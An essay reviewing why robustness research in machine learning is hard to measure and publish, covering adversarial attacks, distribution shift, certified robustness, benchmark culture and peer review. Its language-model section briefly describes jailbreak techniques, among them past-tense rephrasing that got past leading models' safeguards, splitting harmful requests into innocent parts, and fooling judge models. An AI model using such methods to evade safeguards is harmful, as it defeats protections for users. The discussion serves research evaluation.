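The choice of software can also distort a robustness measurement. In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) compared 102 attacks on nine networks and scored each by how close it came to the best result of all the attacks combined. One well-known attack, APGD, scored 90.9% on CIFAR-10 when run from one software library and 26% when run from another. Cinà and colleagues attribute such gaps to small details, such as how many times the attack restarts. An author who picked the wrong library would unknowingly overstate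 the model's robustness.

Automating the attacks doesn't remove the problem. Tramèr and colleagues argue that for any fixed attack, someone can build a weak defence that stops it. They also completely broke two defences that AutoAttack, a standard automated set of attacks, broke only partly. A full evaluation therefore needs a skilled person trying hard to break the defence, and authors have little motive to do this to their own work.

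### Distribution shift

Measuring robustness to distribution shift avoids the upper-bound problem, because accuracy on images from another hospital can be estimated with an ordinary standard error. But the result holds for that hospital, and nobody can list all the hospitals, cameras and weather conditions a model will encounter. If a method improves accuracy by three points under one shift, a reviewer can always ask about another.

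A second, less obvious difficulty is choosing the many settings involved in training a model, such as how fast it learns and when to stop. Researchers try several and keep the best. For clean accuracy, they compare the candidates on held-back examples that resemble the final test. For distribution shift, they are supposed to choose without seeing the data on which the model will be tested, because seeing it would make the test unfair.

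*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) showed how much this matters in domain generalisation, where a model trains on data from several sources, such as photographs, paintings and cartoons, and then has to work on a source it has never seen, such as sketches. Researchers had published dozens of methods for this task, but they used different networks and chose settings in different ways. Many did not explain in their papers how they had chosen the settings.

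Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built a common test called DomainBed and used it to compare eight specialized methods with ordinary training on seven datasets. They tried 20 random combinations of settings for each method and each held-out data source, then repeated the study with new random choices, for three runs in total. Altogether, they trained 45,900 networks. They also compared three ways of choosing the settings.

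| How the researchers chose the settings | Ordinary training, average accuracy on the unseen source | Best special method |
|---|---|---|
| Held-back examples from the training sources | 67.0% | 67.2% |
| Hiding one training source at a time | 63.8% | 64.7% |
| Examples from the test source itself (peeking) | 68.9% | 69.4% |

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found that no special method beat ordinary training by more than one point on average, whichever way they chose the settings. With a good network and careful tuning, ordinary training outscored the best published results on four of the datasets by between 0.8 and 2 points. They complain that nobody could tell from the published numbers whether a method had helped. They do not say that the earlier results were wrong, since part of ordinary training's lead came from using a larger network than most earlier papers had. They also do not rule out better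 methods.

Changing how the researchers chose settings moved ordinary training's average score by about 5 points, from 63.8% to 68.9%. About two thirds of that difference came from Colored MNIST, an artificial dataset in which the colour of a handwritten digit is a misleading clue to its label. When the researchers chose settings using data from the test source, invariant risk minimisation scored 70.2% on this dataset and ordinary training scored 58.5%. When they used held-back training examples instead, the scores were 51.8% and 52.0%. An author could therefore honestly report a gain of nearly 12 points or no gain from the same method, depending on a choice that many papers did not mention.

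Later work has not removed the difficulty. *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022) reports that accuracy on held-back training data still often disagrees with accuracy on the new source, so the model version that looks best in development can do badly in the test. It attributes this to misleading clues that the held-back data share with the training data. It proposes another way of choosing models, but any such rule must make assumptions about how the new source will differ. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz call these assumptions untestable, as only later data can show whether they held.

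Authors also don't know how good a result could be. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz ask why anyone should expect a network to recognise cartoons if it has seen only photographs. Nobody knows whether 67% is close to the best possible, in which case further work on these datasets is pointless, or whether 90% is possible, in which case all of the methods are poor.

The measurement view therefore applies less well to distribution shift. Each score is accurate for the data used to compute it, and a shared test such as DomainBed lets researchers compare methods fairly. But fair comparison on DomainBed removed most of the apparent progress, which left researchers with less to publish.

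### Language models

Work on attackers has largely moved from image classifiers to large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots. In an ICML paper, *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that this shift has made measurement worse. They say the new problems are harder to define, solve and evaluate than the old ones, which researchers had not solved either.

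Researchers generally agreed that an attack on an image classifier was a change to the image, smaller than ε, that produced a wrong label. Jailbreaks have no such agreed definition, because they succeed when the model gives a "harmful" answer and people disagree about what is harmful. There is also no limit like ε, since the attacker may type anything. In some studies the attacker may also retrain the model, which would have made attacking image classifiers trivial.

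Strong attacks are harder to find for language models than for image models because gradients help less with text. An attacker can change a pixel's brightness slightly, but can't change a word slightly. As a result, skilled people still find better attacks than automated searches do, according to Rando and colleagues. This gives the measurement argument serious support, because an automated test of a language model is likely to be a weak attack, and its result a loose upper bound on the model's robustness.

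Evaluation usually relies on a second language model that judges whether an answer is harmful. Rando and colleagues list several faults in this method:

- Many such judges count any answer that isn't a refusal as a successful attack, even if its content is harmless.
- Attackers can fool the judge too.
- A defence that filters answers in the same way as the judge can get a near-perfect score, and still miss everything that the judge misses.

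A defence can also score perfectly by refusing every request, so authors have to show that the model is still useful, and there is no single test for that. Companies update many of the most important models without notice, so a researcher who repeats an experiment a few months later may be testing a different system.

Rando and colleagues discuss four opposing views:

- *Researchers are finally working on the right problem.* Small changes to pixels were always a simplified exercise, so the difficulty may only mean that the field has turned to real security.
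- *Jailbreaks may be easier to stop than adversarial images.* An image classifier has to give the right label in each case, while a chatbot only has to avoid certain outputs altogether. Rando and colleagues reply that an attacker can split a harmful request into innocent-looking parts, and that similar detection methods failed for images.
- *Layers of filters and monitoring may make failures rare enough.* They accept that this protects users, but say that the complexity and secrecy of such systems prevent rigorous testing.
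- *Newer models are already harder to attack.* They grant that this may generally be true, but distinguish between the average attack and the worst one, on which they see hardly any improvement.

The last objection is the most damaging to the measurement view. If each new model takes more time and skill to break, that is a kind of progress researchers can measure. It doesn't give the worst-case guarantee that Rando and colleagues want, but a company deciding whether to release a model may reasonably care about it. Their own advice is compatible with this. They ask authors to state whether a paper is about a real security weakness or about scientific understanding, and reviewers to judge it accordingly. A paper about a real weakness can be valuable without a precise measure of harm, while for papers about scientific understanding they recommend narrow, well-defined problems.

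Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) reach similar conclusions in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*. In earlier research on adversarial examples, the field learned which defences worked because outsiders re-tested them and broke more than 50 published ones. Schwinn and colleagues doubt that this will happen again with language models. They expect many researchers to lack the resources or incentive to check other people's defences, because the models are expensive to run and current attacks are inefficient.

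The usual signs of a faulty test are also less useful for language models than for image classifiers. An attack that can change an image without limit should always succeed against a classifier, so if it fails, the test is faulty. Automated attacks on language models often fail even when the model has no added defence. Differences in software or text formatting can change the result enough to hide a small improvement.

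If Schwinn and colleagues are right that outsiders will check defences less often, authors may find it easier to publish a defence, because fewer people will refute it, but readers will have less reason to believe it. Outsiders have not stopped checking, however. Rando and colleagues cite several later studies that found the robustness of language model defences overstated.

Schwinn and colleagues propose simpler tasks with a clear answer. For instance, researchers could train a model to reveal a secret key only when it receives a particular hidden input, then test whether an attack can extract the key. No judge would be needed to decide whether the attack succeeded. But they admit that simple tasks can miss real weaknesses. For example, people discovered that putting a harmful request in the past tense got past the safeguards of most leading models, a weakness that automated attacks had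 not revealed. Schwinn and colleagues also note that language models allow defences that image classifiers did not, such as filters that read the answer before the user sees it.

### Certified robustness as a reply

Attacks can only give an upper bound on robust accuracy, but a mathematical proof can give a lower one:

certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under the best attack tried

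A later, stronger attack can't invalidate a proof of robustness, so Athalye and colleagues left defences with proofs out of their 2018 study.

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, showed how to get such a guarantee for large image models. Their method adds random noise to many copies of an image, asks an ordinary model to label each copy, and returns the most common label. Suppose 99% of the noisy copies of a photograph come back as "cat". If an attacker shifts the original photograph slightly, the new cloud of noisy copies overlaps heavily with the old one. The share of "cat" answers can therefore fall only a little, and it can't drop below half until the shift is fairly large. The guaranteed distance is

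R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

where σ is the strength of the noise, p is a cautious estimate of the share of copies that get the most common label, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative curve. With σ = 0.5, a share of 90% gives R ≈ 0.64 and a share of 99% gives R ≈ 1.16. These distances are in L₂, with brightness running from 0 to 1. A distance of 1 is enough to change one pixel completely, or 1,000 pixels by 8 levels out of 255 each.

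The formula requires no assumptions about how the underlying model works, so it applies to networks of any size. Cohen and colleagues also proved that nobody can guarantee a larger distance using the same information.

The guarantee has a price. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, the results were:

| Guaranteed distance | Certified accuracy | Clean accuracy of the same model |
|---|---|---|
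| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

More noise allows a larger guarantee but makes the images harder to recognise. For comparison, an ordinary ImageNet network that Athalye and colleagues used was 78% accurate on unaltered images.

Certification is also slow. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies of each image, which took 110 seconds per image. At that rate, one graphics processor would need about 64 days to process the 50,000 images researchers usually use to test ImageNet models. They tested only 500, so the 49% has a margin of error of about 4.5 points either way. The method estimates p from a sample, so each image's stated distance also has up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong.

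The bound can also be far too low. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same label, the method can't certify a distance much beyond 4σ, however robust the model is. Schwinn and colleagues describe a significant gap between what certificates guarantee and what attacks achieve. The proof covers only the type of change it was written for, so a certificate for small L₂ changes doesn't cover rain on the lens or a rephrased question to a chatbot. For rephrased questions, nobody has agreed on a limit within which to prove anything.

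Certified robustness therefore answers the measurement objection well, but only for a narrow class of problems. It may not make the work easier to publish. As of 2022, Zimmermann and colleagues judged that certified defences were still less robust than adversarial training, so a paper with a proof will usually report a lower score than one that shows only that an attack failed. A reviewer who compares a certified score of 49% with an attack-tested score of 55% is comparing the first model's minimum robustness with the second model's maximum, and the first model may be the more robust.

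## The view that benchmark competition favours a single accuracy score

According to the benchmark view, many researchers would still work on clean accuracy even if they could measure robustness perfectly, because the field competes on shared tests and most of those tests produce one accuracy score. A paper that raises the score has an obvious claim to acceptance. A robustness paper usually reports several scores, or one that only makes sense alongside a threat model, and researchers have to persuade reviewers that these are the right scores to care about.

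### From speech contests to ImageNet

From the 1960s to the 1980s, AI researchers had no agreed way to tell whether one approach was better than another, according to *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024), a history based on 45 interviews, archives and about 90,000 papers. The field's main American funder, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), gave large grants to a few leading researchers and asked for little in return. They demonstrated their programs on toy problems, such as moving virtual blocks. One of the 26 language-processing researchers interviewed for *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (Gururaja, Bertsch and colleagues, 2023) recalled the performance metric of that time as "Oh my God it does that?" In the late 1980s, after years of unmet promises, much of the money disappeared.

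In 1985 Allen Sears, a programme manager at DARPA, proposed a contest. Teams would build programs for the same task, such as transcribing speech, and DARPA would test the programs on recordings the teams had not seen. The team with the highest accuracy would win the grant, and every team would have to share its methods.

The first contest, in 1987, had two entries. The entry from Carnegie Mellon University used hand-written rules, and the one from the company BBN Technologies used a statistical model of a kind that linguists had dismissed as "dumb engineering". The statistical model won narrowly that year and decisively the next. The score was crude, since it counted words without regard to how much each one mattered to the meaning, but it settled a dispute that argument alone had not.

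The format spread to other tasks, and conferences began to run contests without the government. The most famous used ImageNet, which then had 1.3 million labelled photographs. In the 2012 contest, a neural network called AlexNet had an error rate more than 10 percentage points below that of any rival. Its design was nearly identical to one from 1989, but it had 60 million parameters, compared with 10,000 in the older network.

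Koch and Peterson argue that the contests then narrowed the field. Researchers built larger networks and fed them more data because doing so reliably raised the score. Publications on neural networks rose sharply after 2013, while work on other kinds of model stayed flat. Koch and Peterson call the result an "epistemic monoculture", a research community with a few dominant organisations, one main line of research and predictive accuracy as its one measure of success.

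They also write that a state-of-the-art score replaced theoretical novelty as a necessary, though not sufficient, condition for acceptance at the main conferences. Taken literally, this is too strong, because ICLR has accepted many papers that break defences without improving any model's accuracy. The publication counts also track methods, so they show a shift from older kinds of model to neural networks, but not a shift from robustness to accuracy. Research on adversarial examples grew during the deep-learning boom and became one of the largest topics at ICLR.

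They also observe that machine learning papers used to include a learning curve, which plots accuracy against the number of training examples, so readers could see which method learned well from little data. Tables of final accuracy have largely replaced these curves. Robustness results also form a curve, because robust accuracy falls as the attacker's limit ε grows, and the curves of two models can cross. A single table entry reports robust accuracy at only one limit, so readers won't see whether the other model is better at a different one.

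### What one number does for an author

In *Data Science at the Singularity*, the Stanford statistician Donoho (2023) sees the same arrangement as the main reason for rapid progress in AI. He names three ingredients: shared data, shared code that anyone can rerun, and challenges, where researchers compete for the best score on a public dataset and a leaderboard ranks them. Progress is slower if any of these is missing. In the $1 million Netflix contest that ended in 2009, for example, teams had the same data and target but mostly did not share their code, so it was hard to build on one another's work.

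With all three in place, a researcher can download a rival's method, change something, rerun it and soon find out whether the change helped. Donoho describes the score as "boiling down an entire research contribution essentially to a single number". A single score is very convenient for someone writing a paper on clean accuracy, because it gives quick feedback on each idea and the author can often copy rivals' scores from their papers for comparison. The author can then easily claim novelty by showing that no earlier method has scored as high.

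Gururaja and colleagues report that the people they interviewed saw benchmark improvements as the only results in language processing that needed no further justification to reviewers. One senior researcher said that the immediate goal of a typical paper has to be "another 2%" and the boldface entry in the table.

Researchers who study attacks on models have common datasets and often common code, but no score that is both quick and trustworthy, because each new defence has to be tested with an adaptive attack designed for it. A student who changes a model can measure its clean accuracy in about a day, but may need weeks to learn whether it has become harder to attack.

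For distribution shift, the score is quick to compute, but researchers first have to agree on a second test set.

### Three models and no clear winner

Even if every score were accurate, researchers would still have to agree on how to combine them. For example, they might test three hypothetical models that recognise road signs on ordinary daylight photographs, on the same photographs altered by an attack within a fixed limit, and on photographs taken at night.

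| Model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (attack) | Accuracy at night |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 10% | 70% |
| B | 85% | 50% | 60% |
| C | 90% | 20% | 80% |

Each model is best in one column. To name an overall winner, someone has to choose weights that add up to 1:

overall score = w₁ × clean + w₂ × attack + w₃ × night

| Weights (clean, attack, night) | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
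| 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 84.0 | 79.0 | 82.0 | A |
| ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ | 58.3 | 65.0 | 63.3 | B |
| 0.5, 0, 0.5 | 82.5 | 72.5 | 85.0 | C |

No row is more correct than the others. The last row would suit a company that expects no attackers, and the second might suit one that expects many. Even with equal weights, the under-attack column affects the result most, because the models differ most there.

The winner also depends on the attacker's limit. Suppose that halving it raises the three models' robust accuracies to 40%, 65% and 50%. With the same models and the same equal weights, the overall scores become 68.3, 70.0 and 73.3, and C replaces B as the winner.

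If models A, B and C came from competing papers, the paper on A could report only clean accuracy. The papers on B and C would have to explain why a lower clean score is worth accepting, and a reviewer could reasonably object to how much weight they gave clean accuracy.

But several scores also give authors several ways to show an improvement. A paper can set a record for robustness to distribution shift while doing worse than earlier methods on calibration, which is how well a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. Reviewers who look only at the first score will see an advance. Having many measures can therefore make robustness papers easier to publish, while making it harder to tell whether robustness has improved overall. The benchmark view is better at explaining why the field struggles to agree on progress in robustness than why an individual paper would be rejected.

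### What researchers say they value

If this view is right, papers should also advertise accuracy more than other merits. Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues (2022) tested something close to this in *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*. They read the abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion of 100 highly cited NeurIPS and ICML papers from 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019, more than 3,500 sentences in all. They noted which properties each sentence presented as desirable and identified 59 such values.

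| Value | Share of papers that promote it |
|---|---|
| Performance | 96% |
| Generalization | 89% |
| Building on past work | 88% |
| Quantitative evidence | 85% |
| Efficiency | 84% |
| Novelty | 77% |

Robustness is not one of these six leading values. That fits the benchmark view only partly, because "performance" covers more than clean accuracy. One of Birhane and colleagues' examples of performance is a sentence about a method that achieves "high robust accuracy". The 96% therefore shows that nearly all of these authors wanted to report good scores of some kind, but not that they preferred clean accuracy to robustness.

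Robustness also appeared in the sample. Of the 40 example sentences that Birhane and colleagues chose at random to illustrate the leading values, three are about attacks or resistance to them. Three sentences are too few to estimate a share, but they show that papers on the subject can become highly cited. Some of the sampled papers also predate most research on adversarial examples.

Birhane and colleagues' close reading of the papers supports the view better than their percentages do. The papers consistently defined performance as average correctness over individual predictions, weighted equally, and did not discuss this choice. Such an average can hide total failure on a rare kind of input. If one road sign in a thousand has a sticker on it and the model misreads every such sign, its accuracy falls by at most 0.1 percentage points. They also found that the papers rarely criticised existing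 datasets or goals, and that researchers reuse datasets for years or even decades.

Two people annotated 40% of the papers, and their sentence-level judgements matched 87% of the time. They agreed only moderately on which values appeared in a particular paper, scoring 0.45 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give. They agreed more closely on how common each value was relative to the others, so the ranking is more reliable than the labels on any one paper. The bigger limitation for the question of publication is that the sample contains no rejected papers, so it can't show whether authors stress performance because reviewers demand it or because they care about it themselves.

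Jiang, August and colleagues (2025), in *Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields*, extended the method to 226,600 papers from 2013 to 2022. They labelled 1,032 sentences by hand for ten values, then built word lists to detect those values automatically. On sentences held back for testing, the lists had F1 scores between 0.71 and 0.88. F1 combines the share of relevant sentences found with the share of flagged sentences that are correct. Computer vision abstracts stressed performance, generalizability and novelty. Operating systems abstracts stressed efficiency and performance, so an emphasis on performance is not unique to machine learning.

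Robustness is not one of the ten values. *Research Borderlands* (2025), which reuses the labelled sentences, gives "robustness" as another name for generalizability. A claim that a model works on five standard datasets and a claim that it withstands an attack could therefore count as the same value. This makes the results of Jiang and colleagues nearly useless for comparing robustness with accuracy, but it may reflect how loosely authors use the words. Jiang and colleagues also found that abstracts in AI subfields mentioned seven of the values more often as the decade went on. That is hard to reconcile with a field that was coming to care about only one value, though authors may just have become better at promoting their work.

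In *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) surveyed people who work on natural language processing (NLP), asking for their own opinions and for a guess at how others would answer. Respondents greatly overestimated how much their colleagues believed in the usefulness of benchmarks.

This kind of mistake could keep benchmark competition going even if few researchers are enthusiastic about it. Authors who doubt that another half point of accuracy matters may still chase it because they assume reviewers care, and reviewers with the same doubts may still ask for it because it seems to be the standard of the field. The survey did not test whether this happens, and its question was about benchmarks in general. But if the explanation is right, telling researchers what their colleagues think might do some good with very little effort.

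The interviews by Gururaja and colleagues also support this view. Many interviewees considered benchmarks necessary, but nearly all found them increasingly insufficient. Some described "pushing numbers" as low-status work that suits graduate students who need publications. They also described a cycle in which researchers apply a new method to every available task and collect the easy gains. When those run out, papers about the method's flaws become more prominent. Their examples were flaws such as bias and inefficiency, but weak robustness would also fit. If this account is right, the disadvantage of robustness work should be greatest just after a breakthrough and then shrink.

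Competition between companies may now matter more than competition between academics. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Culture* (2026) examined the benchmarks that AI developers highlight. Many are presented as broad measures of knowledge or reasoning but mostly test science and engineering subjects, especially mathematics. The study argues that these benchmarks serve market positioning more than scientific evaluation. A company has much more reason to announce a record in mathematics than to announce how often its model fails under attack.

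### Hardt's defence of benchmarks

Critics of benchmarks object, among other things, that researchers can tune their models to the quirks of a test. In *AI as a Sport*, Orr and Kang (2024) add that people often build the datasets through arbitrary processes that miss much of the task. Moritz Hardt, in an article for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, accepts nearly all of the usual criticisms but argues that benchmarks have worked anyway.

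Hardt's explanation is that rankings carry over from one dataset to another, even though scores do not. A model that scores 90% on one set of photographs may score 75% on a similar set, so the 90% is a poor guide to its accuracy elsewhere. But if it scores higher than another model on the first set, it will usually do so on the second. In one of Hardt's examples, the order of popular models on CIFAR-10 largely matches their order on ImageNet. In another, researchers built a dataset called ImageNot from noisy web data and made it as different from ImageNet as they could, apart from its size. When they trained the main ImageNet-era designs on it from scratch, the models ranked in the same order as on ImageNet.

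If Hardt is right, a reviewer is sensible to favour the higher score. A design that gains one point on ImageNet is likely to be better elsewhere too, and the reviewer can check the gain in seconds. No robustness score has a comparable record of identifying methods that prove better in general.

The ImageNot result, though, compares designs that were each retrained on the new data. Under distribution shift, a model has to cope without retraining, so a design can stay on top after retraining and still produce models that fail when conditions change. The main question for the view that accuracy brings robustness is whether clean accuracy predicts performance under shift without retraining. Against attackers, the ranking can reverse. Model A, for example, has higher clean accuracy than model B but much lower robust accuracy. Hardt's argument justifies trusting benchmarks to choose designs, but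 it gives no reason to think that the winner is robust.

Hardt also identifies a problem with combining many tests into one ranking, as a broad robustness benchmark would. Combining them is like holding an election in which each test is a voter. The more varied the tests are, the more the final ranking depends on changes that should be irrelevant, such as adding weak models.

The road-sign models illustrate this if we rank them on each test and average the ranks. A comes first, third and second, for an average of 2.00. B comes third, first and third, for an average of 2.33, so A is ahead. Two weak models then enter, with robust accuracies of 15% and 12% and the bottom two places on the other two tests. B beats both on every test, so its average stays at 2.33. But both beat A under attack, so A drops to fifth on that test and its average becomes 2.67. B is now ahead of A, although neither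 model has changed.

Averaging the scores instead of the ranks would avoid this reversal, but someone would have to choose the weights. Clean accuracy on a single dataset has neither problem, so its advantage over robustness as a basis for competition is partly mathematical, and better reviewing would not remove it.

Benchmarks can also help unpopular ideas. In *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), a collection of researchers' opinions, Andrew Gordon Wilson recalls that deep learning carried a stigma until striking results on a benchmark everyone understood changed people's minds. A robustness researcher facing sceptical reviewers could benefit in the same way if the field had a robustness benchmark it trusted.

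### Robustness as a benchmark

Some people who want more work on safety and robustness therefore want more benchmarks. In the Center for AI Safety's *Devising ML Metrics*, Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside argue that anyone who wants researchers to take up a neglected problem has to define a metric for it. Their advice on how to do this is practical:

- The test should be large enough to detect an improvement of 1%, which usually takes at least a few thousand examples.
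- It should have a clear floor and ceiling, because researchers avoid a test if they suspect that scores are already as high as they can go.
- Current models should do badly on it, so that there is obvious room for progress.
- It should not need frequent updates or human judgement to score, and it should be easy to run.
- It should produce as few numbers as possible. Researchers often resist averaging different categories into one score, and Hendrycks and Woodside call this resistance a very bad idea, because people are much more likely to use a benchmark with a single number.

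With this advice, Hendrycks and Woodside accept the benchmark view's account of how researchers behave and try to make use of that behaviour. Someone has to set the weights for the average, but they would rather have an imperfect average that thousands of people try to raise than eight careful scores that nobody reports.

Robustness to attackers meets these conditions poorly, because testing it well takes human skill and frequent updates. RobustBench, a leaderboard for defences, is one attempt to standardise the testing. Robustness to distribution shift meets the conditions better, and ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks helped to create, is a well-known benchmark for it.

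ImageNet-C takes the photographs normally used to test ImageNet models and damages them with software. It has 15 kinds of damage, including noise, blur, fog, snow and heavy image compression, each at five strengths. The rules ask researchers not to train on these kinds of damage. The benchmark then combines 75 separate results into one number, the mean corruption error:

mCE = (1/15) Σ over the 15 kinds of damage of ( model's total error ÷ AlexNet's total error )

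Each total adds up the error rates at the five strengths. A model that makes as many mistakes as AlexNet on every kind of damage gets 100%, and a lower figure is better. Dividing by AlexNet's error keeps the hardest kinds of damage from dominating the average. Using AlexNet is a convention, and a different reference model would weight the kinds of damage slightly differently. But because everyone uses the same one, an author can report a record in one line of a table, just as with clean accuracy.

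Researchers widely adopted ImageNet-C, a convenient test, after its release in 2019, which suggests that a lack of interest in robustness was not the only obstacle. Developers later began to train vision models on huge collections of web images, many of which are already blurred or heavily compressed. Scores on ImageNet-C rose, but it became unclear whether the models had learned to handle unfamiliar conditions or had already seen similar damage in training. LAION-C, a successor from 2025, replaces these kinds of damage with six artificial distortions that are unlikely to appear on the web. In its first evaluation, many current models performed poorly, but the best ones already matched or beat the best human volunteers.

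This kind of ageing affects tests of distribution shift more than tests of clean accuracy, because a shift test defeats its purpose if the training data resemble the test data. Clean accuracy tests are supposed to have that resemblance, as long as the training data don't contain the test images themselves. ImageNet supported steady improvements in models for nearly a decade, according to Hardt, whereas a shift benchmark can lose its meaning as soon as developers collect broader data. A robustness researcher therefore risks basing a paper on a test that reviewers stop trusting before the paper appears.

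Damaging test images with software can also make a benchmark easier to game, because data from a simple generating process can look endlessly varied but differ in only a few ways. Hendrycks and Woodside make this point about data in general, and they recommend drawing on many sources, such as the web. That would make a distribution-shift benchmark more realistic, but its test images would also be more likely to resemble those that large models were trained on.

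One possible solution is a dynamic benchmark, for which people keep collecting new examples that fool the current best models, so the test gets harder as the models improve. But researchers at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems have proved that progress on such benchmarks can stall after a few rounds, according to the institute's *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*. A changing test also makes it harder to compare this year's paper with last year's, and easy comparison is a large part of why authors and reviewers like benchmarks.

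New benchmarks also have to compete with old ones. A researcher who studied dataset use in machine learning told AIhub that datasets from about 12 institutions accounted for at least half of it. A little-known group with a better robustness test may struggle to get anyone to use it, since authors prefer tests on which their rivals have already published scores.

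## The view that reviewing and careers discourage careful robustness work

Even if everyone trusted the same robustness benchmark, reviewers would still decide which papers to accept and authors how hard to test their own methods. Some researchers think both groups have incentives that favor quick, impressive results over careful, modest ones. They argue that this hurts robustness research most because so much of it depends on careful testing.

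### Carlini's explanation of broken defences

Carlini (2020), in *Are adversarial example defenses improving?*, made this argument after spending two months with three colleagues breaking thirteen defences. Carlini was not worried about the many flawed defences that people post online, since conferences reject a lot of them. The worry was how many broken defences the leading conferences were accepting. Carlini named three causes:

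- Testing a defence properly is difficult, especially for people who trained in machine learning and not in computer security.
- Qualified reviewers are scarce. The most recent ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS had each received between 50 and 100 defence papers, so a few were likely to go to people who did not know how to check them.
- Authors have no reason to try seriously to break their own defence. If they succeed, they have a negative result, and Carlini thought that conferences don't accept those.

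The difficulty of testing is the measurement problem again, but the other two causes are about people. A shortage of qualified reviewers could leave many papers without an expert check. Suppose a conference assigns three reviewers at random to each of 75 defence papers. If half of the reviewers know how to check a defence, about nine papers will have no qualified reviewer. If only a quarter know how, about 32 will have none. These shares are invented, and even when a paper has one qualified reviewer, the other two can outvote them.

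Carlini's biggest concern was the scope of accepted papers. As far as Carlini could tell, researchers had to claim that their defence worked under every threat model, preferably with very high accuracy. Good papers with a narrower threat model "never get accepted". For example, a defence might protect a face-recognition lock against an attacker who can try only a hundred images. That could be useful and true, but a reviewer may object that an attacker with full access to the model would defeat it. Researchers who claim to stop every attacker avoid this objection, although Carlini thought that basically any such claim was wrong.

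Carlini's complaint is about which robustness papers conferences accept, so it is compatible with ordinary acceptance rates for adversarial papers at ICLR. A conference might accept 30% of defence papers, the same share as for other subjects, and still reject the most honest ones.

The essay's evidence is one expert's experience, though, and Carlini doesn't name any of the rejected papers. "Never" is also too strong, because a paper on randomized smoothing, which guarantees robustness only to small L₂ changes, appeared at ICML in 2019. Reviewers may accept a narrow threat model more readily when the paper contains a proof.

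Good tests take time, and researchers with a deadline spend it on things that reviewers require. Carlini did not accuse anyone of cheating. Ten of the thirteen papers included an adaptive attack meant to break their own defence, but these attacks were not thorough enough.

### An author's choice

Suppose a student has spent six months on a defence. The student can submit it now, with a standard attack as its only test, or first spend several weeks on a serious attempt to break it. The following numbers are purely illustrative:

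- Without a strong test, the paper has a 30% chance of acceptance.
- A strong test breaks the defence 80% of the time. An honest paper about the broken defence has a 3% chance.
- If the defence survives, the paper has a 35% chance.

The student's overall chance after testing is

0.8 × 3% + 0.2 × 35% = 2.4% + 7% = 9.4%

Testing therefore cuts the chance of acceptance by more than two thirds, although it is clearly better for readers. The table shows what happens to 100 such defences if reviewers can't tell which untested ones are sound.

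| | Papers accepted | Sound defences among them | Broken defences among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| No author runs a strong test | 30 | 6 | 24, presented as robust |
| Every author runs a strong test | about 9 | 7 | about 2, reported as failures |

Even accepting every defence that survives testing would not change the student's decision, because the overall chance of acceptance after testing would be 22.4%, compared with 30% without testing. Testing would be the better choice if reviewers accepted more than about 29% of honestly reported failures, or fewer than 9.4% of untested defences. It would also be the better choice for a student who already thought the defence had less than a 16% chance of breaking, but few defences are that safe.

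The example leaves out that authors who break their own defence will often try to repair it, so they may publish months later rather than lose the paper. They could also keep the defence and claim less for it, though Carlini thinks reviewers punish this. And an untested defence may embarrass its authors when someone else breaks it, but by then they may already have the job.

The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom studied this type of problem in 1991. According to the summary of their theory in *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), rewards for measurable performance divert effort from contributions that are harder to measure. A reviewer can see the robust accuracy in a defence paper and whether it includes an adaptive attack, but can't easily see how strong that attack was. That would explain why most of Carlini's thirteen papers contained an adaptive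 attack but none contained one that was strong enough.

The same pressure should do less damage to research on clean accuracy. To report a high score, an author has to produce a model that actually scores well on the test set. Reviewers can therefore trust the score, though it may be a poor guide to usefulness.

In *Throwback Thursday*, a blog post written in 2021 and published five years later, the machine learning researcher Colin Raffel (2026) says that careers depend heavily on the number of accepted papers. Raffel had just served on a graduate admissions committee, where many applicants already had several papers at leading conferences. At Google Brain, where Raffel used to work, managers sent round congratulations on the number of papers accepted. The usual ranking of computer science departments counts only accepted papers.

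Raffel thinks this makes it sensible to write many middling papers and resubmit each one until it is accepted by luck. Resubmission makes careful testing look even worse in the student's case. Over three attempts with the same chances each time, the untested defence has a 66% chance of getting in, while testing first gives 21%. The student could also have used the weeks of testing to work on another paper.

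These pressures apply to every topic in machine learning. They put robustness research at a greater disadvantage only if careful work on robustness takes longer or more often ends in a negative result. The re-tests of published defences suggest that both are true for work on robustness to attackers. The argument is weaker for distribution shift, where an author can compute a score quickly.

### How much depends on luck

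Raffel's strategy works only if luck plays a large part in reviewing, and NeurIPS has twice measured how large that part is. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021), by the program chairs of the 2014 conference, describes the first experiment. They chose 170 of the 1,678 submissions and sent each to two separate committees. They split the reviewers at random but divided the area chairs by hand so that both committees had the necessary expertise. The conference accepted a paper if either committee wanted it. Authors knew their paper was in the experiment because they had to answer two sets of reviews.

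Four papers dropped out before review. *Revisiting the Revisit of the 2014 NeurIPS Experiment* (2024) gives the results for the other 166:

| | Committee 1 accepted | Committee 1 rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Committee 2 accepted | 22 | 22 |
| Committee 2 rejected | 21 | 101 |

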